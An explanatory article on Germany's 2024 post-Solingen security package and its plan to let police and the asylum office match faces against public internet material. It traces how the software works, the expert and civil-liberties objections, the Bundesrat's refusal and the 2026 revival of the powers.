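# Germany's 2024 security package after Solingen and the plan to match faces against the internet

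## What the government proposed after Solingen, and why

The security package (*Sicherheitspaket*) is a set of measures on weapons, asylum and police powers that Germany's federal government announced on 29 August 2024, six days after a knife attack in the city of Solingen. It included a plan for biometric internet matching, in which software would compare a person's face or voice with publicly accessible material on the internet to identify or locate that person. The government wanted this tool for the police and for the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF), which decides asylum claims. The police powers failed that October in the Bundesrat, where Germany's sixteen state governments vote on federal laws. A later government revived the plan in 2026.

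On the evening of 23 August 2024, a 26-year-old Syrian stabbed visitors in front of a stage at a festival for Solingen's 650th anniversary, killing three people and injuring eight. Islamic State (IS) claimed the attack, and police arrested the man about a day later. In September 2025 a court sentenced him to life in prison. He had entered the EU through Bulgaria, which was at first responsible for his asylum claim. German authorities had tried to send him back there in June 2023, but they did not find him at his accommodation and did not try again.

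### The package and its two bills

The government set out its proposals in a seven-page paper, *Sicherheitspaket*. On weapons, it planned to ban flick knives, forbid all knives at festivals and similar events, and let the Federal Police, who guard the borders and railways, carry out spot checks without suspicion. On asylum, it wanted to make it easier to expel people who committed offences with a weapon, and to stop benefits for people whose claims another EU state had agreed to handle. Investigators would be allowed to use "face recognition" on public internet data, and BAMF would get a similar power, mainly to identify asylum seekers. The government promised to respect the EU's AI Act in both cases, but critics later contested this promise.

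The three governing parties, the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the liberal FDP, turned the paper into two bills, divided according to whether the Bundesrat, which represents the states, had to approve them. A consent bill fails without the Bundesrat's approval. The Bundesrat can only object to an objection bill, and the Bundestag, the federal parliament, can override the objection. The coalition put weapons and asylum, including the BAMF power, into an objection bill (printed paper 20/12805) and the new police powers into a consent bill (20/12806). The states could therefore block the police powers without blocking the rest. The German Federal Government's *Greater security for Germany* (2024) records that the asylum and weapons law took effect on 31 October 2024, while the Bundesrat rejected the other bill.

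### How a face search works

Face search software finds the face in an ordinary photograph, rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions, and passes it to a neural network. The network turns the face into a template, a string of typically a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on many pictures of many people until templates of the same person lie close together and those of different people lie far apart. The software can then compare two faces by measuring the distance between their templates. No single number in a template corresponds to a feature a human could name, such as the width of the nose.

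Software commonly measures the similarity of two templates by treating each as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions and taking the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and a value near 0 means that the faces have little in common. The software compares the searched face with every other template it can access and lists the closest matches in order, usually with links to the pages where the pictures appeared. The user then has to decide whether any of the candidates is the right person. Voice matching works on the same principle, with a recording in place of the photograph.

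Somebody always comes first in such a ranking, even if the wanted person has never appeared online. A minimum score screens out most of the bad matches, but the remaining errors grow with the size of the collection. If the software wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in a million, a search through 100 million faces will produce about a hundred wrong candidates. (The figures are only an illustration; real error rates depend on the software and on the quality of the pictures.)

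Software matches faces by comparing templates, so before it can compare a photograph with pictures on the internet, somebody must fetch those pictures and compute a template from each face in them. They can do this in advance and store the results in a reference database, or start afresh for every search. The police bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2024), defines matching as a technical check on whether "biometric signatures" agree, ending in a rating of the agreement. That describes the last step accurately, but the bill says of the earlier steps only that software has to bring photographs and videos together in a form that allows comparison. The later dispute over the AI Act is largely about how anyone could carry out those earlier steps.

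### One photograph under § 98d

The bill put the police power in three laws. The broadest provision was a new § 98d of the Code of Criminal Procedure, because every prosecution authority in Germany could have used it for suspects and for anyone else sought in criminal proceedings.

Suppose that a camera in a jeweller's shop records the face of a man holding a gun. The police have a sharp picture and no name. Before they may run it against the internet, specific facts must support the suspicion that someone has committed, attempted or prepared an offence on the list in § 100a, which also governs telephone tapping. Armed robbery is on that list. So are murder and terrorist offences, but also serious forms of fraud and drug dealing, which means that a bill with counter-terrorism in its title reached well beyond terrorism. (In October the coalition switched to the stricter list in § 100b, according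 to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Inneres und Heimat* (2024), the interior committee's report.)

The offence must be on the list and must also be serious in the individual case. A robbery at gunpoint surely is, but a scuffle over a mobile phone perhaps is not, although both may legally count as robbery. Identifying the person by other means must also be hopeless or much harder. If a quick check of their own photo files would produce the name, the police may not search the internet.

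The public prosecutor then applies to a judge. The judge's written order must state whom the police are trying to identify or find, which biometric data they will use and what the accusation is. It must also set out the facts of the particular case and explain why the search is proportionate. If nobody knows the person's name, a description such as "the man in the picture" is presumably enough. If there is no time to wait for a judge, the prosecutor may issue the order alone, but it lapses unless a court confirms it within three days. If it lapses, the police must delete everything they have collected.

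Each order would allow one search completed without technical faults. The police could repeat a search that crashed, but they could not keep a person's face on a standing watch list and search again every hour. The proposal excluded all live material, including live streams of events that show the audience, webcams in public places, and webcams that upload single pictures at short intervals. The police could search other material that everyone can use, including social media, unless it was addressed to a specifically limited circle of people. That would cover a picture on an open profile but not one in a friends-only album. It would not matter who had uploaded the material, and the drafters acknowledged that a search could include pictures and videos that third parties had put online without the consent of the people in them.

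Suppose the software returns five candidates and one of them looks right. The police can check his name against another source, such as the photograph in the identity card register. Once they have confirmed it, they must delete the internet pictures of him that they no longer need. They must immediately delete anything that yields no concrete lead, here the material on the other four. They may not use anything from the core of private life, which the constitution shields from the state. They log the software, the time of the search and the unit that ran it, and they inform the competent data protection authority when the measure is over.

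The authorities must also eventually tell the man about the search, because the bill placed § 98d among the covert measures that require notification. This duty covers only him, not the four strangers whose faces came up with his.

The drafters ruled out an expiry date for any of these powers and planned no evaluation. Data protection authorities would have received a notice after each search under § 98d, but the government would not have had to check after a few years how often the software had found the right person.

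### The BKA and the Federal Police

Four further provisions covered police work outside ordinary prosecution. Three would have gone into the law on the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), the Federal Criminal Police Office.

Under § 10b the BKA could have run a search in its role as the central office that gathers and evaluates information for the country's police forces. It would have needed an existing case to add to, and facts indicating that someone had committed a § 100a offence or would commit one in the foreseeable future. The provision used the same offence list as § 98d but did not require the offence to be serious in the individual case. The BKA could also have searched on behalf of foreign authorities or an international criminal court, but only if German law would have allowed the same search in a domestic case.

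§ 39a covered the prevention of international terrorism and did not require a completed crime. A concrete danger was enough, for example to someone's life or to the security of the state. A person's individual behaviour was also enough if it showed a specific probability that they would commit a terrorist offence within a foreseeable period. § 63b applied similar tests to protecting members of the constitutional bodies, whom the BKA guards, and their premises.

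The Federal Police would have received their own version in § 34b of the Federal Police Act. It covered concrete dangers and expected offences in their field, namely people-smuggling that puts lives at risk and attacks on the safety of rail, air and sea traffic.

These four provisions repeat much of § 98d, including the judge's order, the three-day limit on urgent orders and the exclusion of live material. However, a senior police official applies for the order instead of a prosecutor. Three other protections are missing. The police need not delete all their results when an urgent order lapses, and the bill creates no duty to tell the data protection authority about each search and adds no rule on notifying the target. General data protection law would still have applied.

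### A separate power for the asylum office

A coalition draft of 7 September 2024, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der inneren Sicherheit und des Asylsystems* (SPD, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen and FDP, 2024), would have given BAMF a matching power in a new § 15b of the Asylum Act. BAMF already photographs people who apply for asylum. The draft would have let it compare that photograph, but not a voice recording, with public internet data if the applicant had no valid passport or substitute document, the match was needed to establish identity or nationality, and no less intrusive means would suffice. The power did not depend on a crime or a danger, and BAMF would not have needed a judge's approval.

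The drafters used "identity" broadly, to include a person's country of birth, usual residence, marital status, ethnic group, religion and languages. An official could therefore have searched somebody's old social media page for much more than a name, and some of those facts may matter more to an asylum claim than the name does.

The draft contained safeguards. An official had to compare the faces in each hit by eye, and doubts about a hit could not count against the applicant. (The explanatory notes call for two people to check and confirm the result; the proposed law itself gives no number.) BAMF had to tell applicants beforehand, in terms they could understand, what it was going to do and why. It had to delete the data once it no longer needed them for identification, record the search in the asylum file, log the software and inform the data protection authority. It also had to make sure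 that its software neither developed nor used discriminatory algorithms, and that the procedure remained traceable as far as technically possible. The draft did not exclude live material; the interior committee added that exclusion in October.

The drafters were inconsistent about whether milder means exist. EU data protection law allows biometric identification only on narrow grounds, and to meet them the drafters argued that, without a passport, only this kind of matching makes it possible to clarify identity. Yet a page earlier they had named an alternative, examining the applicant's phone, which BAMF may already do under § 15a. They thought either method might be the milder one, depending on the case. That view is reasonable, since a search of public pictures may well trouble someone less than an official reading through their phone, but it weakens the claim that nothing else works.

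The same draft gives the only cost figures. The BKA expected to spend 38.54 million euros on developing and running the technology over the first five years, and BAMF expected to spend up to the same amount again if the two could not develop it together. BAMF also expected to need the equivalent of 247.8 additional full-time posts, which suggests it would use the technology routinely rather than only for a few hard cases. Two days later, the coalition wrote in the Bundestag's police bill that the costs for the police could not yet be quantified.

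### The case for the powers

The attack offers little support for the face search. The Bundestag's *Mehrere Vorlagen zur inneren Sicherheit überwiesen* (2024) reports that Interior Minister Nancy Faeser (SPD), introducing the bills on 12 September, presented them as necessary consequences of the murders. It also reports that Justice Minister Marco Buschmann (FDP) pointed to a failure of enforcement, since the authorities could have deported the suspect under existing law but had not carried out the deportation. The authorities had registered him long before the attack, and the government's paper praised the police for identifying and arresting him quickly. A face search would not have led to his deportation to Bulgaria, and the drafters did not claim that it would have prevented the stabbing.

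The drafters' main argument was more general and stronger. Investigators may already search public pictures for a suspect's face under their ordinary powers, so the state would gain no access to anything hidden. But they have no practical way to search millions of pictures by hand. Public material also comes in formats and structures that differ from those in police files, and the drafters argued that the police could not use it at all without software. They also wanted an explicit legal basis for such software, rather than relying on general powers written with other methods in mind.

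The drafters reasoned that the earlier the asylum office (BAMF) knows who an applicant is, the better for internal security and the asylum procedure. An applicant without papers may have years of pictures online that link them to a name, a town or relatives, and these could support the applicant's account or show that it is false.

The first argument also shows why the power is serious. If nobody could do this work by hand, the software does more than speed up an existing practice, and it removes the obscurity that people who posted a picture ten years ago could count on. The drafters partly conceded this. In their notes on § 98d, they described the search as an interference with the right to informational self-determination, the constitutional right to control one's own data, and said that the possible use of AI made the interference more intense. They therefore proposed requiring a judge's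 order and limiting the search to a list of serious offences, and the strength of their case depends on whether those limits are tight enough.

In the drafters' best concrete example, police compare a photograph of a terrorism suspect with IS propaganda videos and social media. A match in a video may show where the man was and who was standing next to him, which could lead police to accomplices or to the people directing him. Looking for one of those companions would require a new order, since each order covers one search for one person. A counter-terrorism unit would clearly want this power, but the drafters cited no past investigation that had stalled for lack of it and did not estimate how often the police would use it.

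## Objections from data protection authorities and civil-liberties groups, and the changes they won

The Bundestag's interior committee heard thirteen experts on the bills on 23 September 2024, eleven days after the first reading. The transcript, Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 86. Sitzung* (2024), shows that the experts had three hours to cover weapons, asylum and police powers, with three minutes each for an opening statement. Most of the experts who addressed the face search thought its limits were too loose, including four nominated by the governing parties. The coalition tightened the limits in October but did not specify how the search would work technically.

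### The data protection commissioner

Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider had become Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) only that month. In *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*, Specht-Riemenschneider (2024) accepted that the police need useful tools. But she objected that all the police provisions on matching were too vague and allowed serious interference with the rights of people who had nothing to do with a case. She also thought the provisions were incompatible with the EU's AI Act.

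She wrote that the offence list in § 100a keeps growing and now covers long-running benefit fraud and regular small-time drug dealing. She proposed using the list in § 138 of the Criminal Code instead, which names the planned crimes that people must report if they learn of them.

She was just as worried about whom the police could look for. The first draft of § 98d covered anyone "sought" in criminal proceedings, without making clear whether that included witnesses. If it did, police with a video of a crime at a town festival could have run many visitors' faces against the internet to find possible witnesses, even if the case did not depend on their evidence. § 10b clearly allowed the BKA to search for witnesses, such as an honest customer of a pawnbroker who also deals in stolen goods. § 39a went further and allowed searches for the parents or carers of a child who causes a danger, and in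 some cases for people with no connection to the danger.

The police had to delete data that yielded no "concrete lead", but she thought investigators could avoid this by pointing to a larger open investigation. The BKA provisions also referred to general rules on the further use of data. She feared that repeated searches would leave the BKA with a lasting copy of much of the internet, and she wanted the police to record the result of each comparison and then delete the data immediately.

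She asked what the asylum office's power would add to internal security if the office could use the results only to establish identity. She wanted the law itself to require two people to check each hit, at least one of them qualified to be a judge. She also wanted parliament to decide whether officials should first run the face search or examine the person's phone.

Finally, she complained about the haste. Her staff and the interior ministry had already held constructive talks about lawful police software, and the Constitutional Court was due to rule on the BKA Act on 1 October. At the hearing, eight days before the ruling, she asked the committee to wait for it.

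In the judgment (1 BvR 1160/19), the judges objected that the BKA could secretly watch people merely because they were in contact with a suspect. They also objected that it could store data on accused people in the shared police database as a precaution, without enough reason to expect that those people would be involved in future crimes and without adequate limits on how long it kept the data. The judges let both rules continue in a restricted form until the end of July 2025. The judgment did not concern face search, which was not yet law.

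The ruling settled nothing about searching the internet and affects face search only indirectly, by limiting whose photographs the police may keep in the shared database and therefore which faces they could take from it for a search. It also lends some support to the commissioner's point about bystanders, since the judges did not accept contact with a suspect as enough to justify secret surveillance. The coalition had two weeks to study the ruling before finishing the amendments. The more serious result of the haste was that nobody had worked out the technical side, and waiting for the Court would not have changed that.

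### The other experts

Martina Link, vice-president of the BKA, made the case for the police. She told the committee that the BKA regularly receives tips about alleged IS members, often with a photograph but with a false name or none. It can compare the photograph only with pictures the police already hold, so it cannot identify anyone they have never photographed. She added that a covert search intrudes less than publishing a wanted picture and does not warn the suspect. She asked the committee to keep the wording open to any technology, so that the law would not rule out solutions not yet known in detail.

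Heiko Teggatz, who leads a Federal Police union, wanted more than the bill offered, including live face recognition at railway stations. Philipp Wittmann, a judge at the higher administrative court of Baden-Württemberg, viewed the asylum office's power fairly positively but thought some questions about its use were still open.

Stephan Schindler, a legal scholar at the University of Kassel, took a position between the two camps. His *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (Schindler 2024) answered the drafters' best argument, that the police would only be looking at public pictures. Under the Constitutional Court's case law, an official who reads a public web page does not interfere with anyone's rights, but the state does interfere when it evaluates such material together with other data, as it does in a face comparison.

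He considered the interference serious because the search covers many people who have given no cause for it and cannot tell that it is happening. Some of them never agreed to have their picture online. Against this he weighed the state's duty to fight crime and the fact that such a search does not produce a complete profile of anyone. He concluded that a law could permit the search, but that this bill did not meet the constitutional standard.

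He also noted that the drafters had apparently not considered whether the police may search with a photograph that a computer has aged by twenty years, a face that software has generated from a witness's description, or half a face. Each kind of search would probably produce more hits, many of them wrong.

Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a law professor who appeared for the University of Bremen, cited the Constitutional Court's rulings on number-plate scanners. Under those rulings, the state interferes with a driver's rights even if the scanner discards the plate within a fraction of a second, and he thought the same must hold for a face. He also pointed out that the face-matching power would become more intrusive without any change in the law, because people keep putting more pictures online. Christoph Sorge, professor of legal informatics at Saarland University, advised the committee to take biometrics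 out of the bill and first establish what the police need. Sarah Lincoln, a lawyer at the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which brings test cases on civil rights, called the police powers constitutionally very doubtful and urged the committee to reject the package as it stood.

### The campaign outside parliament

Several organisations campaigned against the face search that autumn, including the Chaos Computer Club (a German association of hackers), Amnesty International, the digital-policy association D64, the American Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decision-making.

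AlgorithmWatch and the Chaos Computer Club warned above all about the loss of anonymity. The state could identify a person from a picture taken by anyone at a demonstration or a party, even without that person's knowledge. The bills limited whom the authorities could look for, but the software would still have had to search everyone else's pictures. Schindler thought this could deter people from posting pictures or attending protests, but nobody had measured such an effect.

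Amnesty stressed discrimination, because face recognition makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The campaigners also objected that the state could run face searches on asylum seekers without suspecting them of anything. The drafters could reply that when an applicant has no papers, the state must somehow check their account. That is a fair reason for checking, but it does not explain why a suspected robber should have the protection of a judge and an applicant should not.

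D64 and EFF accused the coalition of breaking its 2021 coalition agreement, in which the three parties had rejected the use of biometric recording for surveillance and promised to guarantee a right to anonymity in public places and on the internet. The agreement was not legally enforceable. The bills are much harder to reconcile with the promise of anonymity on the internet than with the rejection of biometric surveillance, because one could argue that looking for a single suspect on a judge's order is not surveillance.

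### How many wrong matches?

Sorge told the committee that people should not expect a police face search to be as reliable as unlocking a phone with their face. The phone compares one face with a single stored template, while the search compares one face with millions, and its results are not good enough to rely on alone.

If face recognition software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, people who use it to unlock their phones will hardly ever notice an error. But a search through a billion faces will produce about 1,000 wrong candidates for a single photograph.

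The police can require a higher score for a match. If the software then accepts only one wrong pair in 100 million, about ten wrong candidates remain. But a stricter threshold also rejects more true matches, especially when the online picture is old, dark or taken from the side. An investigator looking for a terrorist may well accept a longer list of candidates to reduce the risk of missing the suspect.

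Human review removes some of the remaining errors, such as a candidate who is clearly thirty years too old. But the software picked these ten people out of a billion because they resemble the suspect, so a reviewer will find them harder to tell apart than ten random strangers. Checking where a candidate lives or was on the day of the crime helps more, because that evidence does not depend on the face.

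Measured error rates vary a great deal with the pictures and the threshold. Teggatz told the committee that a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station had achieved a hit rate of 99.9 per cent. The Federal Police's 2018 report gave a hit rate of a little over 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent, so he may have confused the two rates.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory published more recent figures in December 2025, after testing the software that British police use to search their photograph database. With a fairly low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database still returned a candidate in 0.04 per cent of cases for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. These figures support Amnesty's argument, and they matter particularly for the asylum office because many of its applicants come from Africa and Asia. They do not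 carry over directly to the internet, where the collection is far larger and the pictures are often worse.

### Would it have mattered in Solingen?

Niels Heinrich, a senior Hamburg police officer, told the committee that the bill would have prevented neither the Solingen attack nor the knife attack in Mannheim that May. He was speaking about the weapons rules, but the same is very probably true of the face search, since the authorities already knew the attacker and the police caught him quickly without it. At most, a search might have turned up pictures of him with other IS supporters.

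The government answered more broadly that the next case may be different, and the unidentified IS members Link cited are a good example. Her other example was Daniela Klette, a former member of the left-wing terrorist group Red Army Faction, whom police arrested in Berlin in February 2024 after about thirty years in hiding. A journalist had already found pictures of her online with face search software. Schindler accepted the case as evidence of a practical need.

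The journalist's search is good evidence that a face search can find a fugitive, but weaker evidence for the bill. The journalist used PimEyes, a commercial service that had already collected and processed the faces, and Specht-Riemenschneider thought it generally agreed that the police should not become customers of such a service. Link also gave no figure for the tips that the BKA had failed to resolve, so the committee could not judge whether the cases numbered a handful a year or hundreds.

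### What the coalition changed

The interior committee adopted the coalition's amendments on 16 October, and the Bundestag passed both bills as amended two days later. The table compares three of the powers, using the amended text in the Bundestag committee's report.

| | BKA as central office (§ 10b) | Criminal prosecution (§ 98d) | Asylum office (§ 15b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence list | § 100b instead of § 100a | § 100b instead of § 100a | None, before or after |
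| Who applies to the judge | BKA president or deputy, instead of a less senior official | Public prosecutor, as before | No judge involved, before or after |
| Whom they may search for | Witnesses removed; suspects and possible victims remain | Suspects and victims, instead of anyone sought | Applicants without a valid passport or substitute, as before |
| Contractors | Only from the EU or Schengen states | Same | Same |
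| Regular inspection | By the BfDI, at least every two years | By the competent data protection authority, at least every two years | By the BfDI, at least every two years |
| Government ordinance before first use | Required | Required | Required |

§ 100b lists the offences for which a suspect's computer may be secretly searched. It leaves out betting fraud in sport, which several experts had cited as proof that the bill had little to do with terrorism. But it is longer than the § 138 list the commissioner wanted, and it still includes gang theft. § 98d now also required the offence to be particularly serious in the individual case, while § 10b still had no such test. In the Federal Police's provision, the coalition kept two offences that carry at most five years in prison, although the commissioner had objected to both.

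Removing witnesses largely answered her festival example. In § 39a the coalition also dropped people with no connection to the danger, but kept parents and carers. These changes protect people from becoming the target of a search, but not the far larger number whose pictures the software would examine during the search. The objections from Kipker and the campaigners centred on this larger group.

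The rule on contractors would have excluded Clearview AI, an American company with a very large face database, but not a European company with a similar product. The BKA and the Federal Police would also have had to tell the data protection authority about each search. The first draft had required this only under § 98d and for the asylum office. A judge's order had to name the software and outline how it worked.

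The coalition left most of the technical questions to the ordinance, on which the government would have had to consult the BfDI but would not have needed the Bundesrat's consent. The ordinance was to set out the technical procedure and who could use it. If the search required the authorities to store public pictures, the ordinance was also to specify which ones and for how long. At the hearing, Schindler had asked for the law itself to outline the method. The ordinance only partly met his request, because the Bundestag voted on the power before anyone had described how it would work.

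He had also asked for an expiry date, an independent evaluation and a check of every police hit by a qualified person. The coalition agreed only to the evaluation, which an independent research institution was to carry out over three years. The police provisions still did not require anyone to review a hit before acting on it, and the asylum provision still did not specify how many people had to review one.

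The changes also added some protections specific to the asylum office's face searches. The office could use the results only to establish identity or nationality, and it had to ensure that the applicant's home country did not learn of the search. If a match cast doubt on what applicants had said about their identity, the office had to hear from them. The committee's explanatory notes describe the face search as usually less intrusive than examining a phone, but the law set no order for using the two. The office still did not need a suspicion or a judge's order to run a face search.

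## The Bundesrat's refusal and the return of the plan

On 18 October 2024 the Bundestag passed both bills, and the Bundesrat voted on them the same day. The states had debated the package that morning, before the Bundestag had finished, and broke off at 12:03 to wait for the result. According to the Bundesrat's stenographic record, *Plenarprotokoll 1048* (2024), they resumed at 13:31, voted by show of hands and finished at 13:34. They declined to send the asylum and weapons law to the mediation committee, where the two chambers negotiate over disputed laws, so it could take effect. The Bundesrat's president, Manuela Schwesig, then asked who consented to the bill on police powers, which failed because too few hands went up.

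Schwesig announced only that "a minority" had voted for the bill, and the record contains no tally. The debate clearly supports the accounts that say the Bundesrat refused the bill because states led by the conservative sister parties CDU and CSU found it too weak. Other accounts attribute the refusal to privacy concerns.

### What the states objected to

Florian Herrmann (CSU), the head of Bavaria's state chancellery, called the package an "insecurity package". He complained that anyone can legally compare pictures on the internet with simple tools, while the police could do so only for the most serious crimes, such as murder, and not for robbery, extortion or rape. He also thought it absurd that the president of the BKA would have to decide on such searches personally.

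Herrmann exaggerated. The coalition had just switched to the § 100b list, which includes armed robbery and violent extortion but covers rape only when several attackers act together. The requirement that the BKA's president or deputy apply to a court would have covered only the BKA's own searches, not ordinary prosecutions. But he was right that the October amendments had made the search harder to use.

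Felor Badenberg, justice senator in CDU-led Berlin, made the more careful case. She recalled that journalists, not the police, had found Daniela Klette with face search software, and said that the coalition had weakened the new power too much for it to improve matters. She gave the example of someone who buys rapid-fire rifles, which is not in itself a particularly serious crime, so the police could not compare the buyer's face with propaganda videos. The example works only if the police do not yet suspect an attack, because preparing a terrorist attack is on the § 100b list, but she had that early stage in mind. She also wanted providers to store internet addresses and phone records, which the package did not require, and she offered to negotiate in the mediation committee.

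Marion Gentges, the CDU justice minister in Baden-Württemberg's Green-led government, criticised the package's limited ambition and said that parliament had reduced it further. She did not mention the face search.

Only Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and Bremen, both led by the SPD, objected on fundamental rights grounds, in a written statement. They were concerned about tougher powers in general and criticized § 10b, the BKA's power to search in its role as central office. They did not say how they would vote.

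Even with those two states, the bill could not have passed without conservative support. It needed 35 of the Bundesrat's 69 votes, and an abstention effectively counts as a no. The seven state governments without the CDU or CSU had 26 votes together. Some of the other governments may have abstained because the Greens or the SPD, as coalition partners, disliked the search for the opposite reason. The record does not rule this out, but nobody in the debate said so.

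Michael Ebling (SPD), interior minister of Rhineland-Palatinate, replied for the coalition's side that people who thought the laws did not go far enough should not block the additional security they offered. Only criminals and terrorists, he said, would gain from that. Bernd Krösser, state secretary in the federal interior ministry, added in writing that the police would be able to search the internet for terrorists in hiding, and that the coalition had deliberately gone no further than necessary. Ebling's argument was good if the choice was between this bill and nothing, but the conservatives could reasonably expect a third option, since an election was due within a year and they led the polls.

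### The asylum office's power

The refusal did not affect the asylum office's face search, which became law at the end of October 2024 with the rest of the asylum and weapons bill. The government's 2026 bill replaces an existing § 15b of the Asylum Act with a new version, which confirms that the search was already law.

BAMF still had to wait for the required ordinance. It remains unclear whether the government issued one and whether BAMF has run any searches. In May 2026 the government still could not say how much the search would cost BAMF, which would be odd if the office had been running searches for some time.

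The new § 15b does not require an ordinance, so BAMF could begin as soon as the law took effect and it had the software. Unlike the 2024 version, the new text does not require BAMF to explain the search to applicants beforehand or check each hit by eye, and it does not bar BAMF from counting doubts about a hit against them. General data protection law would still apply, and BAMF could still use the results only to establish identity or nationality. It could have a contractor run the search, but only within Germany or elsewhere in the EU.

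### A second attempt before the election

The governing coalition broke apart on 6 November 2024, before it could make another attempt to enact the police powers (Koever, 2026, *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*). The SPD and the Greens tried again without the FDP on 28 January 2025, less than a week after a knife attack in Aschaffenburg and less than four weeks before an early election.

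The bill from the SPD and Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der polizeilichen Befugnisse* (2025, printed paper 20/14704), kept the main limits of October 2024 on offences, court orders and contractors, and again required an ordinance. It left out § 39a, the BKA's power to search in order to prevent international terrorism. The Bundesrat could veto the 2024 bill because of a constitutional rule about this part of the BKA's work, so the two parties presumably dropped § 39a to keep the states from blocking everything else.

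The bill never became law. Germany elected a new Bundestag on 23 February 2025, and unfinished bills lapse at the end of a Bundestag's term.

### The 2026 bills

The CDU, CSU and SPD have governed together since May 2025, with Alexander Dobrindt of the CSU as interior minister. His ministry published a draft on 12 March 2026, according to *Digitale Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), a lobby register entry by AG KRITIS. The group, made up of infrastructure security experts, says in the entry that it wants to prevent large parts of the plan. The justice ministry contributed a draft on criminal procedure.

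The result was three bills. One changes the Code of Criminal Procedure. Another, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse zur Abwehr von Gefahren* (2026), covers the BKA's work against international terrorism. The third, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026, printed paper 21/6132), covers the BKA's other work, the Federal Police and BAMF. The government states that this third bill contains the parts that do not need the Bundesrat's consent, so another refusal by the states could stop the BKA's counter-terrorism powers but not this bill.

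The table compares the BKA's power as central office in the 2024 version (§ 10b) and the 2026 bill (§ 9a).

| | October 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | § 100b list | Any offence of considerable significance, "in particular" those in § 100a |
| Purpose | To identify or find someone | Also to investigate the facts and find links to other crimes or dangers |
| Whom the BKA may search for | Suspects and possible victims | Also witnesses and contacts, but only to identify or find them |
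| Who orders the search | A court, on application by the BKA's president or deputy | A court only if a body outside the EU runs the search |
| Contractors | Only from the EU or Schengen states | From any country, with extra conditions outside the EU |
| Ordinance before first use | Required | None |
| Evaluation | By an independent institution | None planned |

The offence threshold is now looser than even in the first draft of September 2024, because the new bill uses the offences listed in § 100a only as examples. The bill does require the offence to be of considerable significance in the individual case, which the 2024 version of § 10b did not, but German courts generally take that phrase to include crimes of medium gravity.

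The change in who orders a search is even greater. § 9a lets the BKA run a search itself, or give it to a company in the EU, without an order from a judge or any particular senior official. The new government has thus gone beyond what Berlin asked for. Badenberg had told the Bundesrat in 2024 that the authorities could be trusted with this power because they would work with the courts and need a judge's order.

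### Searches outside the EU

The BKA may send a person's data to a public authority or private company outside the EU only if this is necessary to protect national security and it would be technically impossible or disproportionately costly for the BKA or anyone else in the EU to run the search. The BKA's president, the deputy or an official with a judge's qualifications to whom the president has delegated the task must apply to a court for approval. In an emergency they can order the search themselves, with the same three-day limit as in 2024.

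In its explanatory notes, the Bundesregierung counts terrorism, espionage, sabotage and crimes on a similar scale as threats to national security. An American company could therefore search for a suspected IS member but not for an ordinary burglar. The government also argues that the EU's data protection directive for the police does not apply to national security, and that it can therefore relax some rules on sending data abroad. This argument is open to challenge because the directive expressly covers police work to prevent threats to public security, which surely include terrorism.

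The rules that the BKA could set aside for contractors inside and outside the EU include the requirement that recipients use the data only for the purpose for which they received it. The government does not explain why a contractor would need this exemption. Perhaps it expects commercial services to refuse such a condition.

The cost estimates also indicate that the BKA would buy access to an existing service, although the notes leave open whether it will use its own software or a commercial product. The 2026 bill allows the BKA 12,000 euros a year for face search products and 770,000 euros a year for six new posts, far less than the 38.54 million euros over five years estimated in 2024. The Federal Police would get 8,000 euros a year plus two posts. These sums are too small to build and run a search of the whole internet.

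### From the Bundesrat to the committee

The government sent the bill to the Bundesrat on 1 May as particularly urgent, and on 12 June the states raised no objections (Bundesrat, 2026). This fits the explanation for the 2024 refusal, because the new text resolves most of Herrmann and Badenberg's complaints about the face search.

The Bundestag held its first reading on 8 July. *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (Baack, 2026) describes a half-hour debate on all three bills in front of almost empty rows. The criminal procedure bill went to the legal affairs committee and the other two to the interior committee. On the same day, AlgorithmWatch handed over a petition with more than 167,000 signatures against the package.

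The Left Party rejected the face search altogether. Clara Bünger, one of its members, warned that the state would build a biometric file on millions of people, which a later authoritarian government could use. The Greens wanted to permit the search only under stricter conditions. They had sponsored it in both 2024 and 2025, so they could hardly have rejected it outright. Konstantin von Notz of the Greens predicted that the government's version would end up before the Constitutional Court.

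### The constitutional dispute

Eight experts testified before the interior committee on 21 September 2026. The Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) describes their views as ranging from approval, sometimes with requests for improvements, to complete rejection. Koever reports that almost all except the police representatives wanted changes, and that some wanted the Bundestag to drop the powers entirely.

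The argument that the bill is constitutional begins with the limits it keeps. The BKA may still search only in an existing case, on the basis of specific facts, and when other means would not work. It still may not use live material. It also may not search to generate a first suspicion, or use photographs that it obtained by bugging a home or hacking a device. Alexander Poitz, deputy head of the police union GdP, told the committee that the bill properly separates public data from protected private communication, and that the authorities could retrieve sensitive data only for a specific reason.

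Martina Link, the BKA's vice-president, called the powers up to date and again praised the technology-neutral wording, this time because it would let the BKA use outside services such as PimEyes. Other police organisations had already backed the plan in the spring. The detectives' association BDK argued that investigators need matching powers because criminals now work digitally and across borders. The police union DPolG also wanted the tools urgently, but it complained that the drafters had scattered new definitions of danger across many provisions, and called for a complete rewrite of the laws so that officers could understand them.

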